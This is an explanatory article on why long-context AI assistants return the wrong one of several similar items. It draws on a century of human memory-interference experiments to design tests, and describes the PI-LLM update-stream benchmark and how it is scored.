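# Interference between similar items as a cause of failure in long-context assistants

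## Background: long contexts, similar items and interference

An AI assistant in a long conversation sometimes returns the wrong one of several similar items, even though the right one is still in the text it works from. Suppose a clerk checks invoices 1041 to 1060 in one session, pasting them in one at a time and getting each total from the assistant. The clerk then asks again for the total of invoice 1057, which is $2,315. The assistant answers $1,840, the total of invoice 1047.

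The assistant did not invent that figure, and the correct one was still in the conversation. Psychologists have studied such failures in people for more than a century. They call it interference when a person fails to retrieve an item that is still available because similar items compete with it. Interference might also explain the assistant's mistake, but the conversation may simply have grown too long, or invoice 1057 may have appeared at a point in it where information is harder to retrieve.

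### Tokens, the context window and attention

The assistant runs on a large language model, a neural network trained on a vast body of text to predict what comes next. It processes text in tokens, which can be whole words, parts of words or punctuation marks. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* gives the rule of thumb that one token is about four characters of English, or three quarters of a word.

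Tokenizers also split numbers. Token counts in *Watermark Claims Under Test* (2026) suggest that Anthropic's Claude models group digits in threes from the left, so that 1057 would become 105 and 7, and 1047 would become 104 and 7. This is an inference, because the counting tool gives only total counts, not token boundaries. OpenAI's older GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 split numbers the same way, according to *Tokenization counts* (2024). Alibaba's Qwen models use one token per digit. Under either scheme, the clerk's questions about the two invoices differ in only one token.

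The context is all the text a model can use when it writes its next answer, including the conversation so far. The context window is the maximum size of the context. Anthropic's *Context windows* compares the context to working memory and distinguishes it from the much larger body of text the model was trained on. Documents, instructions, tool results and the model's own replies all count towards the limit. In October 2026, all four models in Anthropic's *Models overview* had a context window of a million tokens. If each invoice, with its question and answer, comes to 400 tokens, the clerk's whole session fills less than one per cent of that.

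The model itself retains nothing of the conversation between answers. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, a guide for developers, describes the interface as stateless, meaning that the developer's program sends the full history with every request. OpenAI describes its basic text requests in the same way. Both companies can also store the conversation on their servers (Anthropic so far only in beta), so that the program sends just the new message. This does not shorten the model's input, and OpenAI still charges for all the earlier tokens. Caching makes repeated text cheaper to process but does not remove it from the context window. The model therefore processes all twenty invoices again when it answers the twenty-first question. The figure $2,315 appears twice in its input, in the invoice and in the assistant's earlier reply.

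The model draws on that text through attention. When the model is about to write the total, it scores each token in the context for how well it matches what is needed at that point, turns the scores into weights that add up to one, and combines information from all the tokens in proportion to those weights. It repeats this many times, in many layers. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* explains that every token can attend to every other, which makes n² pairs for n tokens. The clerk's 8,000 tokens make 64 million pairs. Attention has no built-in exact match like a database query for invoice 1057, which returns only the row with that number. Invoice 1047 differs by one digit, so it gets some weight too.

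### The terms, applied to the invoices

*Unable to Forget* (Wang and Sun, 2025) applies a standard test of human memory to language models. Its terms "key", "value" and "update" suit the clerk's session well, and the table adds the other terms needed to describe it.

| Term | Meaning | In the invoice session |
|---|---|---|
| Key | What a question asks about | The total of invoice 1057 |
| Value | What the context gives for that key | $2,315 |
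| Update | A statement that gives a key a new value | The supplier corrects the total to $2,290 |
| Cue | The part of a question that points to the wanted item | "Invoice 1057" |
| Target | The item that holds the right answer | The text of invoice 1057 |
| Distractor | Any item in the context that is not the target | Each of the other nineteen invoices |
| Rival | A distractor that fits the same cue as the target but carries a different value | The old total of $2,315, once the correction has arrived |
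| Neutral filler | Text that adds length without resembling the target | A long notice about office parking |
| Near-duplicate requests | Requests in one session that differ only in a detail such as a name, number or date | The twenty questions about totals |
| Intrusion | A wrong answer that was correct for another item or at an earlier time | $1,840 or, after the correction, $2,315 |

Strictly speaking, invoice 1047 is a distractor rather than a rival when the clerk types the number 1057, because only one invoice matches that cue. It becomes a rival when the cue is looser. For example, if the supplier Hartmann sent both invoices and the clerk asks for "the total on the Hartmann invoice", both match equally well.

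*Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (Liu, 2026) separates these cases by design. Each context contains a sentence that gives a secret code for a common noun, such as "river". The rest of the context is either neutral filler (random numbers, random words or one repeated sentence) or more sentences of the same pattern. Most of those sentences give codes for other nouns, but some give a different code for "river", and only these are rivals. The distinction is less clear in a working session, because attention depends on the degree of match and 1047 is a near match for the right number.

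Intrusions can be divided in the same way. Chattaraj and Raj (2026), in *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last*, call a wrong answer a same-key intrusion if it is another value of the right key, and a cross-key intrusion if it belongs to a different key. After the correction, $2,315 would be a same-key intrusion, whereas $1,840 is a cross-key one. They separately count answers that contain no value and answers whose value appears nowhere in the material. Classifying an error this way requires a record of everything in the model's context, because $1,840 by itself looks like any other wrong number.

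### Proactive and retroactive interference

Similar items can interfere with each other in two directions. Wang and Sun illustrate their task with three blood-pressure readings from one hospital visit: 120 at triage, 128 ten minutes later and 125 at discharge. A model asked for the latest reading should answer 125. If it answers 120 or 128 because those readings compete with the last one, the failure is proactive interference, in which earlier items disrupt retrieval of a later one. In retroactive interference, later items disrupt retrieval of an earlier one, as when competition from the later readings leads a model asked for the first reading to answer 128 or 125 instead of 120.

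Chattaraj and Raj asked both questions about the same series of values, so the two conditions differ only in the question. Both earlier and later readings can interfere with the middle one. Someone who asks for the blood pressure ten minutes after triage may get the earlier reading of 120, a proactive error, or the later reading of 125, a retroactive error.

Whether interference is proactive or retroactive depends on the order of items in the context, not on the dates printed on the invoices. The clerk pasted in invoice 1047 seventh and invoice 1057 seventeenth, so the answer $1,840 points to proactive interference. The total of invoice 1059 would have pointed to retroactive interference. If the clerk had pasted the invoices in reverse order, $1,840 would have pointed to retroactive interference.

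Neither kind depends on the item being hard to find. With three blood-pressure readings, there is hardly anything to search through. Wang and Sun distinguish search difficulty, the problem of locating an item in a large amount of text, from interference, the problem of telling it apart from similar items. They always test for the last value of each key, so that the rule for finding the target stays simple however many values come before it.

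### Failures that resemble interference

Interference can only explain an error if the right value was in the context when the model answered. A developer should check this first, because software often removes text from a conversation without the user noticing. Anthropic notes that chat products can manage the context window "first in, first out", dropping the oldest messages. Other systems use compaction, which replaces the earlier part of a conversation with a summary. Anthropic warns that a summary that leaves out too much can lose details that turn out to matter later. For example, "checked invoices 1041 to 1060, no discrepancies" would keep the gist of the clerk's session but lose every total in it. A lighter method clears only old tool results, which would include the invoices if the assistant had fetched them from an accounting system.

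In each of these cases the figure $2,315 may be missing from the input, and if it is, the wrong answer is a result of truncation or summarising. A developer can check by logging the exact input behind the failed answer and searching it for the figure. OpenAI's version of compaction makes this harder because the server returns an encrypted item that people cannot read, so the developer can see that the item replaced earlier turns but not whether it kept the figure. An input that is too long for the window is easier to spot, since Anthropic's developer interface rejects it with an error message.

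Catastrophic interference happens in training, when a network learns new data and the changes to its weights damage what it had learned before. McCloskey and Cohen, who coined the term in 1989, trained a small network on sums that add one and then on sums that add two, and found that it could no longer do the first set. The clerk's problem is different because the twenty invoices leave the model's weights unchanged. Chattaraj and Raj also distinguish interference in training from in-context interference, which arises among items that a language model processes together. A new conversation that contains only invoice 1057 removes all competition from the other invoices, but a fact lost in training stays lost in every conversation until someone supplies it or retrains the model.

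A model can also answer wrongly because it never had the information. The training data for Claude Opus 5 stop in May 2026, according to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, so they don't cover a tax rate that changed in September 2026. A private invoice is normally outside the training data whatever its date, and the model can know its total only from the context. If the clerk had skipped invoice 1057 by mistake and the assistant had still answered $1,840, the error would look the same on the screen as the one in the opening example, but the context would not have contained the right figure.

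### Length, position, competition and earlier errors

Once the log shows that the total was in the context, three possible explanations remain: the length of the context, the distance of invoice 1057 from the end, and the number of similar invoices. An ordinary session can't separate them, because each further invoice increases all three.

The first explanation is that length itself reduces accuracy. Anthropic uses the term "context rot" for the loss of accuracy as the number of tokens grows. It attributes this loss to a limited "attention budget" that each new token depletes, and to training data in which short texts are more common than long ones. If length were the only cause, the notice about office parking would reduce accuracy as much as the same amount of text from other invoices, and cutting either would help equally.

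The second possible cause is position, since an item may be easier or harder to retrieve depending on whether it is at the beginning, middle or end of the context. Moving invoice 1057 would test this, as long as the surrounding material doesn't determine the result. *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) controls for this by varying the filler as well as the position. The tests place the target task among school mathematics problems with worked solutions, the same kind of problems without solutions, or unrelated encyclopedia and news prose, in contexts of about 8,000, 32,000 and 64,000 tokens.

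The third possible cause is interference, or competition between similar items. Liu tests for it by keeping the context length and the evidence's position fixed and changing only the surrounding text. In the clerk's case, this means leaving invoice 1057 where it is and replacing the other nineteen invoices with the same number of tokens of neutral filler. If the assistant then reliably gives the right total, neither length nor position can explain the difference. The three causes may also act together, so it is useful to know how much each contributes when deciding whether to shorten the context, reorder it, or include fewer similar items.

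Conversations add a fourth possibility, because the context also holds the assistant's own replies, including any wrong ones. Self-conditioning is a model's tendency to make more errors when its own earlier errors are in the context. *Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human-AI Conversations* (2026) describes a related problem that can occur even when no earlier reply contains a wrong figure. Each reply reflects how the assistant understood the task at the time, so an early misunderstanding stays in the context after the user has cleared it up. *The Cost of Conversation* (2026) studies models that answer questions about videos. It separates the effect of spreading a task over several turns from the effect of keeping the earlier replies, and considers wrong replies as a separate question.

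The fourth explanation overlaps with the third. If the assistant had already given $1,840 for invoice 1057 earlier in the session, that reply would be both one of the assistant's own errors and a rival in the strict sense, because it gives the invoice a second total. A tester can separate the two explanations by planting wrong replies only about other invoices, so that invoice 1057 still has a single total, and comparing the results with those from a history of correct replies. The tester only needs to edit the history, since Anthropic's interface accepts earlier assistant turns that the model never wrote.

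## Which experiments on people to model a test on

Psychologists have had to separate interference from other causes since their first experiments on it. In 1893 John Bergström timed people as they sorted a deck of 80 cards into piles, according to the word or picture on each card. He then shuffled the deck, moved the piles to new places and timed a second sort. It took considerably longer, and people often repeated moves from the first. They might have been tired, so Bergström also had them sort two decks with different words or pictures from each other. This kept the amount of work the same but removed the overlap, and the two sorts took almost equally long. As MacLeod recounts in *Interference theory*, a handbook chapter on the history of this research, Bergström concluded that the old associations still existed and were interfering with the new ones.

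A test of an assistant needs the same kind of comparison, using equally long material without the competing items. Later psychologists varied what people had to retrieve, which cue they got and how long they waited. These designs suit tests of different problems with an assistant.

| Problem with the assistant | Human design | Comparison condition | What the comparison isolates |
|---|---|---|---|
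| A corrected total replaces an old one | Paired associates: the same cue gets a new answer | New cues with new answers | The cost of a shared cue |
| A run of near-duplicate requests | Short-term recall over similar trials, followed by a change of category | A last trial from the same category | The interference that has built up during the run |
| Many facts about one supplier | Cue overload and the fan effect | A supplier with only one fact | The cost of each further fact |
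| A log of changing values | Memory updating | Fewer updates, or fewer values to track | The persistence of replaced values |
| A note that part of the context no longer counts | Instructed forgetting | The full list, all valid, and a short list | How much interference the note removes |

### One cue with two answers

In paired-associate learning, people memorise pairs of words and later see the first word of each pair as a cue for the second. To create interference, the experimenter teaches two lists with the same cues but different answers. Kliegl and Bäuml (2021), in *Buildup and release from proactive interference*, give the example of *house–rent* in the first list and *house–lease* in the second. Psychologists often call this design A-B, A-C, where A is the shared cue and B and C are its two answers. In the control condition, A-B, C-D, the second list has new cues and new answers, so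 people learn just as many pairs but no cue has two answers. People typically recall the newer answer less well in the A-B, A-C condition, and the difference measures proactive interference from the shared cue.

For the clerk, the equivalent is an invoice whose total the supplier later corrects. In the matching control, the conversation has the same number of messages, but the later figure belongs to a different invoice. This control still contains some interference. McGovern found in 1964 that people remembered a first list less well after learning an unrelated second list than after learning no second list. To measure the full effect of the extra material, a tester needs another condition with neutral filler in its place.

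According to Kliegl and Bäuml, extra practice on the old pairs lowers recall of the new answer, and extra practice on the new pairs raises it. The nearest equivalent to practice in a conversation is the number of times each total appears, including in the assistant's own replies, so a tester should make each total appear equally often.

When people give the old answer, they may have lost the new one or may only have failed to produce it. In 1959 Barnes and Underwood checked both answers by showing people a cue while they were learning the second list and asking for the answers from both lists. With more practice on the new list, people recalled more of the new answers and fewer of the old ones. Because people didn't have to choose between the two answers, competition between them seemed an unlikely explanation for the forgetting. Barnes and Underwood concluded that the old associations had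 weakened, much as a trained response in an animal fades when the reward stops.

Psychologists call this weakening unlearning. The method gives people unlimited time and room for both answers because, according to Delprato, this makes them less likely to confuse the lists or to let one answer briefly block the other. The conclusion remained in dispute. According to Wixted (2004), in *The Psychology and Neuroscience of Forgetting*, Slamecka showed in 1966 that people don't unlearn old associations when they learn new ones in the laboratory.

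The method is useful for an assistant even though unlearning can't occur in one, since a conversation doesn't change the model's weights. *When Context Changes* (2026), which draws an analogy between human memory and errors in language models, notes that the old and new statements both stay fully visible in the context window. If the assistant lists both totals of invoice 1057 in the right order when the clerk asks for both, but gives the old one when the clerk asks for the current total, then the right figure was available and the assistant failed to select it.

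The form of the question also affects how much interference a test finds. In 1914 Heine found strong retroactive interference when people had to recall nonsense syllables, but none when they only had to recognise them. Postman and Keppel reported in 1977 that proactive interference built up only in tests of recall. Other researchers did find interference in recognition, but an open question is still more likely to reveal it than a multiple-choice one.

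### Why the stronger direction changes with delay

The A-B, A-C design can also show whether earlier or later items interfere more, but it needs a separate control group for each direction of interference. For proactive interference, the control group learns only the second list, after a rest or an unrelated task. For retroactive interference, it learns only the first list and then rests. All groups should have the same delay between learning the tested list and taking the test.

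Retroactive interference was stronger than proactive interference in several early comparisons. Melton and von Lackum found this in 1941 with lists that people learned in a fixed order, and McGeoch and Underwood found a smaller difference in 1943 with paired associates. The leading theory of the time was that the two lists compete, which harms both equally, but that people also unlearn part of the older list while they learn the newer one.

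An experiment by Underwood in 1948 showed that delay affects which of two lists people recall better. People learned an A-B list and an A-C list in quick succession. Five hours later they recalled the second list better than the first. After two days they recalled both equally well, because they had forgotten part of the second list in the meantime and nothing more of the first.

Studies often find no proactive interference on an immediate test but typically find it after a delay. Kliegl and Bäuml explain this with an account that Underwood suggested in 1945. People can tell two lists apart by how recent each one seems, which is easy just after they have learned the second. As days pass, the difference in recency fades, so the cue brings back two answers with little to show which came last. Wixted reports that psychologists no longer accept a rival theory, in which associations from the first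 list are unlearned during study of the second, then gradually recover and compete again.

The timing of learning also matters. Underwood and Ekstrand found proactive interference when people practised the old list in a single block, but none when they spread the practice over four days. Underwood and Freund found less of it when three days separated the two lists. Both schedules probably made the old list easier to tell apart from the new one.

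A model therefore can't be compared against a single human result. Chattaraj and Raj found that proactive interference was the stronger kind in all 39 models they tested, and describe this as the inverse of the pattern usually reported for human paired associates. In Underwood's experiment, people recalled the newer list better after five hours but not after two days, so any such comparison has to state the delay. The closest equivalent to a delay in a model's context is the amount of text between the last item and the question, which a tester should keep fixed when comparing proactive and retroactive interference.

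### Does time or other material cause forgetting?

Psychologists' dispute over memory decay is a precedent for the question of whether assistants fail in long contexts because of the length or the content. Early psychologists generally assumed that memories fade with time unless people use them. McGeoch objected in 1932 that time by itself explains nothing, and that the cause must be something that happens during that time.

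His main evidence included a 1924 study by Jenkins and Dallenbach. Two students lived in the laboratory, learned lists of nonsense syllables at various times of day and night, and took tests after different intervals. They forgot far less while asleep than over the same length of time awake. If time alone caused forgetting, they should have forgotten equally in both conditions. The study tested only two people, but Ekstrand found a benefit of sleep again in 1967.

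A model doesn't sleep, so an older experiment by Robinson is easier to adapt. In 1920 he had 15 people study four-digit numbers for three minutes, then spend another three minutes studying more four-digit numbers, multiplying such numbers, studying consonants, studying poetry or reading prose. Only studying more numbers made recall of the original ones considerably worse. Robinson kept the interval constant and varied how similar the activity was to the original task. A tester who replaces the clerk's other invoices with neutral filler can likewise add intermediate conditions, such as calculations with similar figures.

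In 1957, Underwood compared studies in which people had learned a list perfectly and taken a test a day later. People forgot only 20 per cent of the list in some studies and nearly 80 per cent in others, although the lists and participants were similar. Wixted explains that nearly all of this variation came from the number of lists people had learned earlier in the same laboratory, which means researchers had been measuring proactive interference without knowing it.

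Interference can also build up across trials in a test of an assistant. If a tester runs fifty trials in one conversation, the earlier trials can interfere with the later ones, and an average over all fifty hides the change in accuracy. Starting a new conversation for each trial prevents this. A tester who wants to measure the build-up should report accuracy separately for each trial number.

Underwood went on to argue that earlier learning causes most forgetting, but this didn't explain why sleep helps memory, since sleep protects people only from later material. Ekstrand therefore taught people an A-B list and then an A-C list. Half of them slept for the next eight hours and half stayed awake. Sleep improved memory for both lists, even though the better-remembered old answers should have competed more strongly with the new ones. The most likely explanation is that sleep protected people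 from retroactive interference from ordinary waking activity.

Wixted goes further, arguing that A-B, A-C experiments mainly explain forgetting in the laboratory. He attributes everyday forgetting to mental activity of any kind, which disrupts new memories before they stabilise. The finding that spaced practice removes proactive interference supports him, because people rarely learn in a single block in daily life. This is a serious objection to using word lists as a theory of everyday forgetting, but it matters less when they are a template for testing an assistant, because the clerk pastes in twenty similar invoices one after another, and the text in a context doesn't need time to stabilise.

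### A run of similar requests

The clerk's series of questions closely resembles the Brown-Peterson task. On each trial, people receive three consonants, count backwards from a three-digit number so that they can't rehearse, and then recall the consonants. In 1959 Peterson and Peterson tested intervals from 3 to 18 seconds. Recall was almost perfect after the shortest interval and below 10 per cent after the longest. This looked like decay, since the numbers people counted seemed too unlike the consonants to interfere with them.

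Peterson and Peterson had averaged over many trials, however. In 1962 Keppel and Underwood looked at the first three trials separately and found that a single earlier item was enough to cause a severe loss. According to the summary in Berman, Jonides and Lewis (2009), people forgot little or nothing on the first trial, however long they waited. *Short Term Forgetting in the Absence of Proactive Interference* reports two experiments that directly tested whether interference from earlier trials explains all the forgetting in this task. Each person took the test only once. People still forgot a significant amount, although less than in a long series, so earlier trials account for only part of the loss.

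Wickens, Born and Allen extended the task in 1963 by changing the material. In what became the standard version, people recall three words on each of three trials, all from one category such as fruit, and their recall declines from trial to trial. On the fourth trial, the control group gets three more fruits and the other group gets three animals. The group that switches to animals does much better than the control group. Both groups have completed the same number of trials, so tiredness can't explain the difference. Wickens called this effect release from proactive interference. Malmberg, Criss and colleagues (2012) note that in his experiments with groups of three letters, recall after the switch rose to nearly the level of the first trial.

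Wickens found that a change of meaning, such as a new category of words, produced considerable release from interference, whereas a change in word length typically did not. In the clerk's session, moving from invoice totals to delivery addresses would be a change of meaning, but moving from totals in dollars to totals in euros might not be enough to produce release.

*When Does Episodic Memory Contribute to Performance in Tests of Working Memory?* estimates that interference builds up over about four or five similar trials and concludes that most of it comes from the last three or four. A short run is therefore enough to test people. There is no reason to assume this is true of a model, so a test should include both short and long runs, for example with 2, 5, 10 and 20 requests before the critical one.

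Another control keeps the category the same. *The cost of proactive interference is constant across presentation conditions* compares items that recur from trial to trial with items that appear only once. Performance was about 15 per cent lower with the recurring items, whatever the presentation condition. A tester could use the same few customer names throughout one run of requests and new names for every request in another, keeping the length and the kind of question the same in both.

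Gardiner, Craik and Birtwistle asked in 1972 whether release depends on how people take in the new items or on how they retrieve them. Their participants saw three outdoor games on each of three trials, then three indoor games on a fourth. People who heard nothing about this change showed no release. Those who heard about it before they saw the indoor games did, and so did those who heard about it only at recall. This last group studied the games without the hint, so the hint must have helped them at retrieval. Later work suggests that retrieval isn't the whole explanation, and Kliegl and Bäuml conclude that both stages generally contribute.

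This is probably the easiest of the human designs to apply to an assistant, because only the final question changes. In one version, the clerk asks for the total of invoice 1057. In the other, the clerk adds a detail from the context that no other invoice shares, such as "the one from the Danish supplier". If the assistant answers correctly only with the added detail, the total was available but the original cue was too weak to single it out.

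Gunter and colleagues applied the release design to television news in 1980. Viewers remembered fewer items as reports on similar subjects followed one another, and recalled more when the subject changed. Interference therefore also builds up with connected, meaningful material, which is closer to an assistant's work than groups of consonants are.

People differ in how much such a run affects them. Kane and Engle found in 2000 that people with a larger working-memory capacity, who can keep more information ready for use while doing something else, suffer less from proactive interference. It is unclear which causes which. MacLeod mentions better control over encoding and retrieval as a possible reason, but also that interference may be what makes working memory seem limited. A capacity score and an interference score may therefore partly measure the same thing.

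### Many facts about one thing

Interference also occurs when all the material is current. For example, a supplier may have an address, a bank account, a discount and a contact person, all of them correct. *Interference and Forgetting* describes McGeoch's explanation that when several responses share a cue, retrieving one can block the one a person wants, whether the wanted response came earlier or later.

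Cue overload is the rule that a cue becomes less effective as more items depend on it. Watkins and Watkins proposed it in 1975, when they attributed the decline over successive Brown-Peterson trials to growing proactive interference. The rule explains the fruit trials, because "fruit" is the cue for three words after the first trial and nine after the third, while "animals" is the cue for only three when people switch. Several mathematical models of human retrieval include this kind of rule.

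Anderson measured a similar effect in 1974, now known as the fan effect. Participants memorised sentences that each placed a person somewhere, such as "the baker is in the museum". Some people and places occurred in only one sentence and others in several. Participants then saw test sentences and judged whether they had learned each one. The more sentences a person or place had occurred in, the longer participants took to decide. The people and places that occurred only once serve as a control within the same list.

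In 1981 Anderson gave participants extra practice on the interfering material until they recalled as much of it as of the control material, but they still took longer to respond. Interference in people can therefore persist after accuracy has recovered. A model's response time depends mostly on how much text it reads and writes, which makes it a poor measure of interference, so a tester has to make the task difficult enough for accuracy to fall.

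To adapt the design, a tester could write forty facts about suppliers and vary how many of them concern Hartmann, from one to twenty. The remaining facts would be about other suppliers, one each, so that the total length stays the same. The tester would always ask about the same Hartmann fact, kept in the same place. This measures how much recall suffers when more facts share the name "Hartmann", but it doesn't distinguish proactive from retroactive interference. MacLeod notes the same ambiguity in the original fan effect. Paired associates are the better choice for a tester who needs to know which kind of interference is present.

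A test with many questions can also create its own interference. In 1970 Smith, D'Agostino and Reid had people study seven categories of seven words each and then gave them the category names one by one. The later a category came in the test, the fewer of its words people recalled. Psychologists call this output interference. If a tester asks an assistant about ten Hartmann facts in one conversation, the last question follows nine similar questions and answers. Asking each question in a separate copy of the conversation is safer, or at least varying the order of the questions.

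### Values that keep changing

A log in which the same few keys keep receiving new values is closest to a memory-updating task. Yntema and Mueser used an early form around 1960. People heard a stream of messages about several variables and answered questions about each variable's current state. Unlike in the A-B, A-C design, a key can go through many values, and only the latest one is correct.

Oberauer and Vockenberg (2009), in *Updating of working memory*, had people remember letters or spatial patterns in different positions and replace them up to 20 times in a trial. Vockenberg's doctoral thesis, *Updating of Representations in Working Memory* (2006), describes three experiments of this kind in detail. In the first, 22 adults saw one letter on the left of a screen and one on the right. Each time they pressed a key, a new letter appeared on one side. They had to replace the letter they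 remembered for that side and still remember the other. The number of updates varied at random from one to twenty, so they didn't know when a trial would end. At the end, they typed the current letter for each side, and on average they got both right in 90 per cent of trials.

Tracking more values made the task harder. In another experiment, 12 students got 97 per cent of trials completely right with two letters but only 72 per cent with five. Some of that drop would occur even if accuracy per letter stayed the same, because five letters give more chances for an error than two. A tester who varies the number of keys should therefore report accuracy per key as well as per trial.

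Vockenberg measured interference by how long people took to make each update. When a letter returned after three updates, they were generally slower if it had switched sides than if it had returned to the same side. The same number of updates had passed in both cases, so the difference must come from a lingering link between the letter and its former position. In the first two experiments, this difference was no longer measurable after four or more updates. In the third, where participants had more practice and worked faster, it lasted longer in some conditions.

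Wang and Sun cite Oberauer and Vockenberg for the claim that human interference levels off, so that after a certain point more updates do little further harm. The thesis supports a narrower conclusion, because its analyses show how long an old link affects the speed of updating and don't plot accuracy against the number of updates. An effect that fades after a few updates is compatible with a plateau, as is the finding that interference in short-term recall comes mostly from the last three or four trials. Other experiments are evidence against a plateau. Bugelski found in 1948 that items from a first list still intruded when people had reached a tenth, and in Underwood's comparison of studies, people forgot more the more lists they had already learned. Before claiming that people reach a plateau and a model doesn't, a tester should have people do the same task with the same number of updates.

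It is also uncertain whether people in such tasks update their memory as the list goes on. Vockenberg describes experiments from 2005 by Ruiz, Elosúa and Lechuga, in which people had to report the most recent items of a list. They often included items from just before those, which they should already have discarded. The researchers suggested that people try to retrieve the latest items when the list ends, instead of replacing items one at a time. A model that receives a whole log in a single input also has to find the latest value at the end. A test in this form measures retrieval and gives little evidence of whether the model could maintain a running record.

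Some experiments measure the removal of the old value separately. *In Search of the Executive Cognitive Processes Proposed by Process-Overlap Theory* uses tasks in which people remember three items and update them between 1 and 16 times. Before each update, a signal shows which item will change, and the new item follows either 200 or 1,500 milliseconds later. The longer gap gives people time to remove the old item first, and the resulting gain in speed indicates how efficiently they remove it. In a log for an assistant, a separate line could cancel the old value some distance before the new one appears. A control log would contain an equally long line that cancels nothing.

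### Instructions to forget

If people can deliberately discard old items, telling them which ones no longer matter should reduce interference. Wang and Sun cite Festini and Reuter-Lorenz (2014) as evidence that people benefit from instructions to give less priority to earlier, interfering material.

Muther's 1965 experiment shows which controls such a claim needs. People studied 20 items and were told they could forget ten of them. They remembered the other ten considerably better than people who had to remember all 20, but not as well as people who had studied only ten, so the instruction removed only some of the interference. An equivalent test for the clerk would compare a session with 20 valid invoices, a session with 20 invoices and a note declaring ten of them void, and a session with only ten invoices. Without the ten-invoice session, a tester could see that the note helps but not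 how much interference remains.

*Removing information from working memory with a delay* summarises four newer experiments in which Dames and Oberauer made the same two comparisons with lists of up to six words. After each word, a signal showed whether people had to remember it. The words they were free to forget became less accessible, and they remembered the others better. One early explanation for such benefits is that people stop rehearsing the unwanted items and spend the time rehearsing the rest. A model that reads the whole context at once has no rehearsal time to reallocate, so it may not benefit as people do.

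Success may also depend on what people do with the unwanted item. In *Changes to information in working memory depend on distinct removal operations*, participants kept an item in mind, replaced it with another, suppressed it or cleared their mind, and then took in a new item. If the new item came from the same category as the old one, they encoded it less precisely after keeping, replacing or clearing, but not after suppressing. Replacing an item was therefore not enough to stop it from interfering. Testers can go further with an assistant than experimenters can with people, by deleting the old value from the context and asking the same question again.

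## Building a test from a stream of updates

PI-LLM, a test Wang and Sun published in 2025, extends the A-B, A-C design from two answers per cue to as many as 400. Anyone building a similar test has to choose the words, their order, how many keys to ask about and which value to ask for. Some of these choices change the result considerably.

### The stream and the question

Each input begins with an instruction that lists the keys to track and mentions that a question about their values will follow. The stream of updates comes next, and the input ends with a question about the current value of each key. Wang and Sun illustrate this with three keys that receive four updates each. In the table, the numbers in brackets give each update's place in the stream and are not part of the input.

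| Key | First value | Second value | Third value | Last value (target) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| visual art | Braque (1) | Pollock (3) | Basquiat (5) | seascape (9) |
| tools | hook remover (2) | plunger (6) | ruler (8) | hammer (11) |
| landform | moraine (4) | plain (7) | valley (10) | dune (12) |

The right answers are seascape, hammer and dune. Wang and Sun count the first value as an update, so a key with four updates has one target and three competing values. They order the updates at random, except that no key gets two updates in a row.

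In the main experiment, 46 keys receive between 3 and 400 updates each. At 400 updates, the stream has 18,400 entries. For any one key, 399 of these are rivals of the target and 18,000 belong to other keys.

### Scoring the answers

Accuracy is the share of keys for which the model gives the last value. The question specifies one sentence pattern for all answers so that a program can find them. The program in *PI-LLM Bench*, which Wang and Sun published under the name giantfish-fly, accepts only an exact match. It counts "Seascape" as wrong if the correct value is "seascape", and it also counts missing keys as wrong. An answer of fewer than 680 characters that contains the word "error" scores zero, which could matter in a short test about error logs. A tester should therefore keep the raw answers and read some of them.

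The program also skips any input too long for the model's context window, so a model with a small window isn't tested on the hardest levels, which raises its average. Models are comparable only at levels that all of them completed.

Each run draws new words, so an unusually easy or hard combination has little effect on the average. Chattaraj and Raj, who used nearly the same design, found that results can vary widely from run to run. With 200 or more values per key, models tended to get either more than 85 per cent of the last values right in a run or less than 5 per cent, so an average of 45 per cent may not describe any of the runs. The 46 answers in one run aren't independent, so a tester should treat each run as a single observation. Chattaraj and Raj did at least five runs per level. They stopped when the 95 per cent confidence interval had stayed narrower than ten percentage points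 for two runs in a row, or after 50 runs (20 for reasoning models).

### How accuracy falls

Wang and Sun tested 35 models, all before 6 May 2025. Accuracy fell in every model as the number of updates grew. The fall was roughly log-linear, meaning that each doubling of the updates lowered accuracy by about the same number of percentage points, so going from 10 updates to 20 lowered it about as much as going from 200 to 400. Models with 50 to 150 billion parameters (the weights that training adjusts) began with perfect accuracy, but all but one had dropped to zero at 400 updates. Larger models declined more slowly.

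On the project page, Wang explains the data format with an example row for OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which shows 100 per cent accuracy at 2 updates, 82 per cent at 12 and 25 per cent at 400. Accuracy drops by 57 points between 12 and 400 updates, a 33-fold increase. On a logarithmic scale, that is an average drop of about 37 points for each tenfold increase in updates, or 11 for each doubling.

Between 2 and 12 updates, the slope in the same row is only 23 points per tenfold increase, so the line is not quite straight. A tester who wants a single slope should leave out the levels at which a model still scores close to 100 per cent. An invoice whose total changes once has two updates in this sense, so it is at the easy end of the scale.

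giantfish-fly puts human accuracy on the task above 99 per cent and refers readers to the paper for the procedure. The paper describes no participants or procedure, so this figure can't serve as a baseline.

### The endurance score

A slope does not show where accuracy begins to fall. Wang and Sun therefore summarise each model with an endurance score, the area under its accuracy curve when the number of updates is on a logarithmic scale. They plot the score from 0 to 1, where 1 would mean perfect accuracy at every number of updates.

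The three figures for GPT-4.1 are enough to estimate its score roughly. From 2 to 12 updates, the curve covers 0.78 on the logarithmic scale at an average accuracy of 91 per cent, which gives an area of 70.8. From 12 to 400, it covers 1.52 at an average of 53.5 per cent, which gives 81.5. The total is 152.3 out of a possible 230.1, so the score is about 0.66.

Chattaraj and Raj score a model by integrating its accuracy, in per cent, over log₁₀(N + 1), where N is the number of values per key and runs from 3 to 300. The maximum score is about 188. GPT-4.1 scored 118.6 for last values, or 63 per cent of the maximum, which is close to the figure from Wang's example row, though the two ranges differ slightly.

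The program from giantfish-fly uses the same name for a different score. It averages accuracy across all runs, weighting each run by the logarithm of its number of updates, so a run with 400 updates counts 8.6 times as much as a run with two. The documentation specifies base 1.5, but the base cancels out. Scores from the three methods are not interchangeable, and each method's score also depends on the range of updates tested.

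### Words or arbitrary strings

The keys in PI-LLM are category names, and the values are words from those categories, with 400 words per category. Wang and Sun chose this design to stay close to experiments on people. Chattaraj and Raj also used real words, because artificial strings might cause errors unrelated to interference.

Using a different category of values for each key also makes it unlikely that one key's value will intrude on another. A model that has to name the current tool can rule out "seascape" by its meaning, without checking which key it belonged to. It can't rule out an invoice total this way, because $1,840 could belong to any invoice. To test for the clerk's original problem, a tester should use numbers or codes from the same range for every key.

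Both studies also use bare key-value pairs. A real log adds dates, reasons and full sentences, which might make the latest value easier or harder to find. Results from bare pairs are evidence of how well a model picks the last of many values, but only indirect evidence of how well it works with medical records or contracts.

### Shuffled or sequential order

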